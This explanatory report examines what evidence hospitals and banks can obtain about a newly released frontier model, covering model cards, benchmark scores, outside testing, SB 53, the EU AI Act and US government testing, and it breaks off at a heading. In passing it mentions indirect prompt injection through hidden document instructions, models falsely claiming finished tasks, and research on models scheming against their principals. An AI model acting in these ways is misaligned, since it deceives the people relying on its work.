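# Independent evaluation of a newly released frontier model before use in healthcare and finance

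## What can be tested before a new model is used

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at the time of its release. The company that trains and releases it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is the developer. A hospital, bank or other institution that uses the model is a deployer. Often another company, the supplier, builds a product on the model and sells it to deployers. A deployer can often start using a new model on the day it is released, before anyone has published a test of it on that deployer's kind of work.

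Developers test their models before release, often at length. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) pointed out that the word "evaluation" covers very different activities. Some people use it only for tests of the model itself, while others include studies of the model in real use and its effects on people. So a developer can truthfully describe a model as thoroughly evaluated while a hospital still has no evidence about the use it plans.

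### A hospital and a bank

A hospital might want to use a model released last week to draft its discharge summaries, which tell the doctors who take over a patient's care about the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. A clinician takes 15 to 30 minutes to write one, according to Stanford University (2026). *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that late or inadequate summaries raise the risk of medication errors and preventable readmissions.

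A bank wants the same model to draft credit memos, which set out a borrower's finances and ability to repay for the people who decide on a loan. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists such drafting among the uses of generative AI in commercial lending, along with extracting covenants, the conditions a borrower must keep to. In these uses the AI does not calculate the credit score. The Canadian bank BMO already uses a drafting tool in some of its commercial underwriting. According to BMO's *Aura* (2026), the tool drafts commentary for credit submissions, and underwriters check the text and remain accountable for the decision.

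Our hospital and bank also plan to have a person check every draft. They worry most about severe errors, meaning outputs that could seriously harm a patient or customer if someone acted on them. For example, a summary might omit that the doctors stopped a blood thinner, or a memo might leave out a covenant the borrower has already broken.

### From the end of training to first use

The developer tests the model first, partly during training. The tests that most directly affect the decision to release a frontier model cover a few extreme harms. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the Forum's members check whether a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or mount sophisticated cyberattacks, and whether it could carry out AI research autonomously. For a first comparison with older models, they mostly use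 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and can finish within days. A model close to a danger threshold needs closer testing, which in early 2025 took from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers found something worrying.

Outsiders who get access to a model before the public may include evaluation bodies, trusted business partners, customers, and red-teamers, who attack the model to find its weaknesses. Third-party evaluation is testing by a body that is neither the developer nor the deployer. Pre-deployment testing includes any third-party evaluation done before release, as well as the developer's own tests. Anthropic let some customers run their own tests on its model Claude Fable 5 and published their comments in the launch announcement. A bank in that group would have learned something about how the model handled the bank's work, while everyone else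 saw only the short published comments.

Developers release a new model with a model card, often called a system card for frontier models, which reports the model's tests, intended uses and limits. The release can happen in stages, and the card can be revised after publication. Fox Business reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* that OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 to selected enterprise customers first, with wider access and availability on Amazon's cloud to follow within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date, but OpenAI revised it on 9 September. The revision added a warning, missing from any copy a hospital saved on the first day, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

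Next, someone has to connect the model to the institution's systems. The supplier of the hospital's electronic health record will probably do this for the hospital. The bank might do the work itself and rent the model through a cloud company. Testing can't answer some of the questions that come with buying a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a successor to Fable 5, lists a default of 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, with exceptions for eligible customers. A hospital has to settle the retention terms before it sends any patient's notes.

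Local validation can begin only then. The deployer tests the model on its own cases, in the product and setting where staff will use it. One form is a silent run, in which the model works on live cases and the institution records the output but nobody acts on it. Live use usually starts small. BMO, for example, moved its tool from targeted testing into selected underwriting workflows. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 paper by Rao, Keller and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment to include such partial operation.

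At each step, different people know different things:

| Step | Who holds the information | What reaches the hospital or bank |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Developer: training data, full results, versions without safeguards | Usually nothing yet |
| Early access | Developer and chosen testers: results on unreleased versions | Little or nothing before launch |
| Release | Developer: raw outputs and unpublished tests | The model card, prices and terms of access |
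| Integration | Supplier: instructions to the model, choice of input data, its own tests | Whatever the supplier agrees to disclose |
| Purchase | Supplier and deployer: the contract | Answers to the questions it thought to ask |
| Local validation | Deployer: its own cases and the errors found in them | The outputs, though perhaps not the instructions behind them |
| Live use | Deployer: corrections, complaints, outcomes. Supplier and developer: planned changes | Its own experience, plus any notice of changes |

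For a model released last week, the first three steps are over and the rest have barely begun. Published studies from the later steps will cover older models. For example, Mehri and colleagues tested summaries for patients discharged in April 2025, and their study was published in April 2026. Each test result also applies to one snapshot, a fixed version of a model identified by name and date, and the snapshot on sale may be different.

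### The model and the product built on it

The doctor and the credit analyst both work with a product built around the model. The product gives the model instructions (the prompt) and documents, may connect it to tools such as a calculator or database, and passes its output to a person. Changing any of these can change the quality of the drafts, even if the model stays the same.

A small Stanford experiment shows how much the procedure around a model can affect its results. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) took the records of 30 hospital patients and had senior physicians pick three facts per patient that a good discharge summary must include. Several models then wrote summaries, first from a single prompt with all the notes attached, and then through a multi-step procedure that drafted a summary from the admission note and the last progress note,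 worked through the remaining notes in order, and checked for unsupported statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts with the single prompt and 65% with the procedure, so someone who knew only that a product "uses GPT-4o" could not have told which figure to expect. The sample was small and came from one service, but every model tested did better with the procedure.

The documents a model receives matter as much as its instructions. Mehri and colleagues studied a tool from the health-record company Epic at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Laboratory results, vital signs and imaging findings reached the model only if somebody had mentioned them in a clinical note, so an abnormal blood value that no one wrote about could not appear in the summary, however capable the model. Epic chose the model and keeps the exact prompt secret, and the hospital could not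 replace the model. The bank faces the same problem with retrieval, the automatic search for documents to put before the model. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) gives the example of chatbots that find and summarise third-party research for credit memos. If the search returns last year's report, even a faultless summary of it is wrong for the memo. External tools can help with arithmetic. Mao and colleagues warn that models may calculate unreliably without them, and favour designs in which ordinary software does the calculations.

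Some errors come from how a product combines its parts. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier Epic tool at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. GPT-3.5 first summarised each long note. GPT-4, which could not take in a whole record at once, merged these into daily summaries and then into lists of what had changed from day to day. A last prompt, which the hospital's team had spent six weeks refining, turned all this into a narrative. The summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. A benchmark of GPT-4 alone would have been unlikely to reveal this, and newer models that can read more text at once make the workaround unnecessary.

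Human review is also part of the product, and the model's errors can survive it. Small and colleagues had residents, doctors still in training, revise AI-written and physician-written accounts of 100 hospital stays. The residents had ten minutes to read the record and three to edit each text. They changed less of the AI drafts (31.5%) than of the physicians' drafts (44.8%). Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found the physician's text freer of false statements in 26% of comparisons, and the AI's in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI versions were more complete. The Groningen researchers switched editing off to measure the model's output alone, although clinicians there must review and edit the text in routine use. Their figures therefore don't show how accurate the final documents are or how well reviewers correct errors.

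Even what a developer sells as "the model" includes safeguards and settings that can affect its output. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one underlying model with different safeguards. Its published scores for Fable 5.2 mostly use the highest available effort setting, but a hospital might choose a cheaper one. Anthropic also sends many of the biology and cybersecurity queries flagged by Fable 5.2's safeguards to less capable models. Notes on an unusual infection might conceivably trigger the biology safeguard, and then a different model would write the draft. The hospital would have to test the finished product to find out whether this happens.

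A test of one product also doesn't show how its underlying model would perform in other uses. If a hospital finds that its product writes good discharge summaries, it has learned little about how well the same model would answer patients' questions, and nothing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital's result applies only to the old version of the product.

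### Four claims that need different evidence

When people call a new model "tested" or "safe", they may mean any of these:

1. The model poses little risk of catastrophe.
2. The model scores well on general tests.
3. The model, inside a given product, does this task accurately in this institution.
4. Using the product improves results for patients or customers.

The first claim requires tests of dangerous abilities and of the safeguards against their misuse. Experts describe how a disaster might happen, then test whether the model would make it easier, for instance by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary online resources. The hospital and the bank cannot run such tests, so they have to rely on the developer and its outside testers. The results matter to them, as to everyone, but have little bearing on the accuracy of their drafts, because a model that cannot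 help someone build a bomb can still leave a drug off a medication list.

General test scores, the second claim, are the easiest evidence to find. A good score needs a benchmark that suits the ability in question, published test conditions and an accurate margin of error. An accurate margin is often missing. NIST warned in 2026 that common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. For example, a score on a fixed set of questions differs from expected accuracy on new questions of that type. Relevance is the larger problem for our two institutions. The results table for Fable 5.2 includes coding, computer use, science and general knowledge work, but has no row for discharge summaries or credit memos. Such scores can help the bank decide which models deserve a trial, but they cannot replace the trial. *A five step roadmap to closing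 the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluation methods often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

An institution can test the third claim only on its own cases. Qualified people must compare the product's drafts with the underlying records and count the errors, with severe ones counted separately because averages can hide them. In Groningen, blinded clinicians gave the AI and physician summaries the same median total, 14 out of 15. Yet both reviewers would have trusted 279 of the 292 physician-written summaries for routine use, and only 249 of the AI summaries. They both rejected nine of the AI summaries. The choice of cases also matters. Of 1,065 patients discharged that week, only 300 had a finished physician's letter to compare with, and the other cases may have been more complicated. The researchers also left out six cases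 in which the tool failed to produce a summary. This is reasonable when comparing texts, but in daily work somebody would have to write those summaries by hand.

Testing the fourth claim requires comparing results with and without the product, ideally with random assignment. For the hospital, the relevant results include medication errors and readmissions. For the bank, they might be how long creditworthy borrowers wait for a loan and how many loans go bad. Such evidence is scarce, and what gets reported is often something easier to measure. In the Dutch pilot that Nadalini (2026) described in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, 91.3% of users intended to keep the tool, but the time it saved was hard to measure. Stanford University reported lower burnout scores among clinicians who used its summary tool, which is a real benefit to clinicians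 but not a patient outcome. NYU Langone planned a randomised trial, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, but its stated measures were the quality of notes and the time doctors spend on them. BMO expects its wider use of AI to cut underwriting time by roughly half by fiscal 2028, but it could meet that target without making better loans.

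## Reading the developer's model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) introduced the model card as a one- or two-page document to accompany each trained model. The card would state the intended uses and the uses to avoid, describe the test data, and break the results down by groups of people and by conditions such as lighting. One example was a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Such a model does only one task, so a buyer could compare the task on the card with the one it had in mind.

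A frontier model isn't built for a single task, and its card is a different kind of document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Most of the first 138 deal with catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, misuse and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). Another 27 cover the model's possible welfare, and about two cover healthcare. The card has no heading for results by patient group, the kind of result Mitchell and colleagues cared most about. Its headings on bias cover politics, elections and a standard test for stereotypes. Anthropic warns in the card that output quality varies by language, which a hospital in Groningen would want to follow up.

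### Health and finance in the newest cards

In early December 2026, the newest general models from the three leading developers are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Launch posts, model cards and safety reports cover different topics, so finding out what a developer has published about health or finance means combining information from all of them.

In Google's case, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's general release on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, gives the same date for its card. The index has sixteen entries for Gemini models dated 2026, several with nearly identical names, so a hospital that asks its supplier for "the Gemini card" may get the wrong one. One card may also not be enough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for an older model, lists intended uses without naming health or finance,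 and refers readers to the previous model's card for limitations and acceptable use.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is another separate document. Its misuse chapters cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and another chapter covers loss of control. The word "biological" in its contents list refers to help with weapons, not medicine.

The boldest claims about finance are in the launch material. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of Google's post, reports the company's claims that Argon excels at multi-step work in finance and other fields and ranks first on the Vals Index. That index combines finance with coding, legal and tax work, so a model could lead it without being the best at finance. The description attached to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits Fable 5.2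 with a "new bar" in finance, but the page has no headed section on finance, as it does for coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering.

Scores are easier to find for the June model, Claude Fable 5. A third-party summary of Anthropic's card gives two health scores and one finance score. The table includes them with the other health and finance content described here. In its last column, "general ability" means the claim that a model scores well on general tests.

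| Model | Health or finance content | Origin of the test or statement | Version it concerns | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | HealthBench 62.7; HealthBench Professional 66.0 | OpenAI, a competitor, created the tests | Fable 5 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5 | General ability |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Vals Finance Agent v2, 56.31 | Vals AI, an evaluation company, created the test | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | General ability |
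| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | HealthBench and HealthBench Professional; no section named for finance | Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself | Final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, unless a section states otherwise | General ability |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | "New bar" in finance | Anthropic's launch page | Fable 5.2 | Nothing, until a named test backs it |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | First place on the Vals Index | Vals AI's index, cited by Google | Argon | General ability across several fields |
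| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Safer handling of requests to help commit fraud | OpenAI's launch overview | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards against misuse |

In the last row, OpenAI describes how the model responds when a user wants help with a fraud. A bank can't infer from this that the model would notice a fraudulent set of accounts. A bank that is offered GPT-6.2 Astra also needs results for that version.

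Relevant tests can also be hard to recognize by name. The section on professional work in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card includes OfficeQA, a set of questions about decades of US Treasury bulletins, which is closer to a bank's documents than its name suggests. The section also includes a version of GDPval, a collection of tasks from many occupations, including some in finance and healthcare. An overall GDPval score doesn't show how the model did on the few tasks that resemble a credit memo.

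For intended use, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card refers readers to the company's usage policy, which sets out prohibited uses and adds requirements for high-risk ones. The version that took effect in September 2025 counted healthcare, insurance and finance as high-risk. It required businesses to have a qualified professional review any output that goes to consumers, and to disclose that AI was involved. These requirements apply to the customer and are worth knowing before signing a contract, but they don't show how often the model makes errors, such as getting a medication list wrong.

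Some of the most useful findings for our hospital and bank are outside the healthcare pages. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. That is a good reason to test what the model does when a borrower's file lacks a figure. Anthropic also found it less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. It was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside a document. This matters to the bank because borrowers supply many of the documents the model would read.

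*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding from the biology tests that Fable 5.2 tends to cite literature that is only superficially relevant. Anthropic was studying whether the model could help with dangerous research, but a doctor who relies on the model's references has the same problem. None of these findings gives an error rate for discharge summaries or credit memos, though each suggests something to try in local validation.

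### Working through one score

The reader should first ask which of the four claims each number in a card supports: low risk of catastrophe, good general scores, accuracy on this task in this institution, or better results for patients and customers. Launch material can move between these claims without marking the change. Google reported that its own engineers submitted over 35% more AI-agent-written code with Argon, and that they had to undo changes nearly a third less often. Evidence about results in real use is scarce, but this evidence concerns programmers at Google.

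The remaining questions are about how the developer got the number. Which snapshot did it test, and with what tools and instructions? Who or what graded the answers? What was the number compared with, and what did the failures look like?

Fable 5 scored 62.7 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations in which a language model grades each reply against criteria written by physicians. The score supports the claim of general ability but is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 summarizes long patient records. It is the percentage of available points earned, not the percentage of replies that were correct or safe. Fable 5 could have lost points for failing to ask a helpful question as well as for failing to send someone to the emergency department.

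Next, the hospital should check which model snapshot the card's results describe. Of the twin models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it can buy only Fable for general use. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later it corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The hospital should therefore note which name appears beside the health score and keep a dated copy of the card. It should also note that Anthropic has since released two newer versions.

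A buyer also needs to know what effort setting was used for the health score, whether the model could search the web, and what standing instructions it had. The same set of corrections changed the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A hospital product built on the model would have different instructions, written by the supplier.

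HealthBench uses a model to grade responses, and OpenAI originally used GPT-4.1. If another developer uses a different grader, part of the difference between its score and OpenAI's may come from the grading. A good model card would name the grader and report how often it agrees with physicians.

A reader can estimate the sampling error even if the card omits it. If each conversation's score lies between 0 and 100, the standard deviation can't exceed 50, so the 95% margin for an average over n conversations is at most 1.96 × 50/√n. For 5,000 conversations this is about 1.4 points, so a five-point gap between two models is unlikely to be an accident of which conversations were in the test. For only 33 questions it is 17 points, and most differences between good models would be smaller than that. Even if the finance score of 56.31 came from 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, the margin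 would exceed four points and the two decimals would mean nothing. The formula covers only sampling error, not errors caused by a biased grader or an unsuitable test.

Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards. Numbers shown side by side in a chart may therefore come from different settings and graders. A comparison with physicians would be more useful to a hospital, provided the physicians had the same information as the model and a realistic amount of time. The hospital would also want to know how many replies contained severe errors, and to read a few of them.

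The hospital can reasonably conclude that Fable 5 answered health questions well enough under Anthropic's conditions to merit a trial, but it still has no evidence about the model's summaries. The bank is slightly worse off because the contents of the 5.1 card include no section for the Vals finance test. A bank that relied on the June score can't use that card to see whether the next version did better.

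### What audits of these documents found

Missing details like these are common. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and others had proposed. STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological danger, but most of its questions would suit a medical test just as well. They include how many items the test has, which exact version was used, who graded the answers, how uncertain the results are and whom the model was compared with.

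For most benchmarks, two analysts separately checked each criterion, and all three authors then settled disagreements, by vote if necessary. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met. Individual benchmarks met far fewer. The best-documented one in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

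One of their cases shows how much such details can matter. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which OpenAI ran in an easier format where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creator, SecureBio, later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only the identical scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on this test. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

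A different gap in the Gemini report was that it compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. Reed and colleagues note that this comparison is flawed because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

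The audit covers only three reports, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed of their time, and all three came out before the standard existed. It also measures only how well developers described their tests, not how good the tests were. Practice may have improved since, but at least one complaint persists. Writing about the Fable 5.2 card in November 2026, Mowshowitz objects that it is unclear what score on the biology tests would have crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold.

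Broader surveys have reached similar conclusions. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what they disclose about them and what happens after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall partly reflects new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. The lack of information about use and effects is a problem for a hospital that wants to know how the model has performed in other hospitals.

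*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews how 186 developer release reports and 183 evaluations published after release covered social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. It also draws on interviews with developers' staff. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and unequal performance more thoroughly. For our two institutions, this suggests looking beyond the model card for evidence on particular groups of patients or borrowers. Outside researchers can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows some details, such as where the training data came from.

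### What the law makes developers disclose

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the developer of a new frontier model to publish a report by the time of release. The report must cover the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, supported languages and types of output, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a general framework for managing such risks.

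Parts of the Fable 5.1 card look like direct answers to this list. Anthropic notes that Claude is multilingual, that it outputs only text and that readers can contact the company through its support page. In the same section, the company names its compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies powers to check it. The paper also notes that New York and Illinois have taken up similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

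All this helps with the claim about catastrophe but hardly helps with the other three. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A tendency to drop medications from discharge summaries would not count. A developer can comply fully with SB 53 without running any clinical or financial tests. A separate US rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to disclose details of their predictive tools, but regulators have moved to end its "model card" requirements.

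The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can demand technical documentation, which for the most powerful models includes evaluation results. Developers must also give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.

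Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information that developers must give these companies. It includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the kinds of system it can go into, its size and architecture, the formats and maximum size of inputs, the tools needed for integration, and information about the data. It does not include test results. A supplier could argue that nobody can understand a model's limits without them. Under the voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, developers promise to answer such companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

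The documents go to the supplier of our hospital's health-record system, and the hospital will probably see them only if its contract with the supplier provides for that. A bank that builds its own memo tool on a rented model may have better access, since the Act would probably treat it as one of the companies entitled to the information.

### The reasons for withholding detail

Developers have reasons to withhold some information. A test of knowledge about weapons can contain dangerous information. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which inflates their scores. Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors and the details of their safeguards from attackers.

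The argument that examples are too dangerous to publish is sound for some weapons questions, but Reed and colleagues found that developers can usually black out the sensitive part of an example and still leave readers with the important information. STREAM also gives credit when an outside body has seen the withheld details and vouches for them. The argument rarely applies in medicine and lending. For example, a question about reconciling two medication lists would not help an attacker. Privacy law may prevent developers from publishing real patient or customer records, but they can illustrate the same task with invented cases.

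Contamination is a better reason to keep tests private. It applies to every field, and a bank would do well to keep its own test cases private too. But a single published example reveals little, and Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one for private tests such as the 33-question bioweapons test in the Opus 4 report. Disclosing the number of questions, the margin of error, the grader, the model version and the date the developer built the test can't cause contamination. OpenAI added information of this kind to the GPT-6 Astra card after release, clarifying which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

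Trade secret claims are harder to judge from outside, because a carefully developed prompt may have commercial value. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A buyer can ask for a similar description of what was withheld, or offer to read the details under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer still won't say how many cases a health score is based on, trade secrecy is a weak explanation.

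A more ordinary reason may be that few customers ask. In the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, disclosure about social impacts often became a lower priority unless it helped sell the product or a regulator required it. No regulator requires a frontier model's card to include a clinical error margin, so the incentive has to come from buyers. A hospital group or bank gives the developer a reason to report the version, the number of cases and the severe errors if it makes reporting them a condition of purchase.

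## Checking what outside testers did

A model card is the developer's own account, but many cards also list outsiders who tested the model before its release. Our hospital and bank still need an independent check, and how far this testing provides one depends on what the outsiders tested, which version they had, and whether they could have published a bad result.

### From the contract to the published result

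An outside test starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement because OpenAI will show them confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or subsidised use of its models, and some decline. The company says no payment depends on the result.

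Next, the developer decides how much access to give. OpenAI's testers normally get a model that the company considers ready for release, but some got more access for GPT-5, released in 2025. Those looking for cyber and biological dangers tried versions with and without safeguards, since a refusal can hide what a model can do. Several testers could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. For some tests, OpenAI provides a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, however harmful. Hospitals can't buy that model, so a reader should check which version each finding concerns.

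Outside testers usually have little time. Under its current scheme, the US government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other early users, much less time than most clinical studies take. Testers may also be working on an early checkpoint, a version saved before the developer has finished the model. If the developer then keeps changing it, the test results apply to a slightly different model from the one on sale.

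"Tested by" can refer to several kinds of work. In a report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes testers who check the developer's own work, testers who bring their own methods, and specialists who supply staff or expertise the developer lacks. Checking may mean rerunning a test with the same prompts and scoring, or reading documents to judge whether the test measures the right thing or whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. A tester who only reads documents can spot a bad argument but will probably miss a mistake in how the developer ran the test.

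OpenAI chose a review of this kind for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Criminals might retrain such a model for biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI did the same retraining to see how dangerous the model could become. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results. It changed parts of its procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. The rejected suggestions are worth reading because they show what else the reviewers wanted.

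The developer then reads the testers' draft. OpenAI checks it for accuracy and confidential information, and testers need its approval to publish. One contract excerpt treats everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. Another exempts noncommercial research on the public version. Under terms like these, a tester who found a serious fault in May might have to wait for the June release and find the fault again in the public version before publishing it.

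Finally, OpenAI regularly summarizes some of the results in its system cards, and testers sometimes publish fuller reports. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the security company Irregular both published reports on GPT-5. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against the people they work for, published one on OpenAI's o1. The hospital should look for the tester's own report first. If there isn't one, it can't tell whether the tester had nothing to add or the developer withheld approval to publish.

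### The US government's tests

The US government's main public-facing tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST. Its first agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The public has no right to the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

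A bank looking for CAISI's work should search under both CAISI and its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term implies no particular level of ability.

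A bigger problem for buyers is that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. In June, US senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop, and asked them to let it publish where possible. In July CAISI still released assessments of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, jointly with its British counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3. But in November Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that publication had stopped. A hospital can therefore read CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, which it may never consider buying, but not on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

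CAISI is also short of money and leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to a letter from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, one director lost the job after four days in April and the next resigned in July after three months. NIST's director has filled in since. Two former officials told Burke that CAISI was recently asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear this could lead to findings being softened to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring CAISI more influence and money.

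A second federal programme focuses on hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, directs security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together. The order does not require developers to get a licence or permission to release a model.

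The details were left to a voluntary framework, which officials finished at the start of August and the administration has kept private. The threshold for a covered model is classified but the framework is not, and a White House official told Axios that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). People briefed on the framework said it leaves out open models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) and covers closed ones with "state-of-the-art" abilities, without clearly defining the term. The companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), but the public does not know who the trusted partners are. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official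 says*, 2026).

Federal agencies were sued over the programme in early September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September, Watson and Rinaldi reported for CBS News that the White House had yet to release the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It does not appear to have done so since.

Developers have also promised outside checks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page accord that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls on dangerous abilities, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this. Banks organise their risk management in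 a similar way, but their arrangements are subject to law and supervision. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a developer later advertises an independent audit under the accord, the bank should ask for the auditor's name and the scope of the work.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

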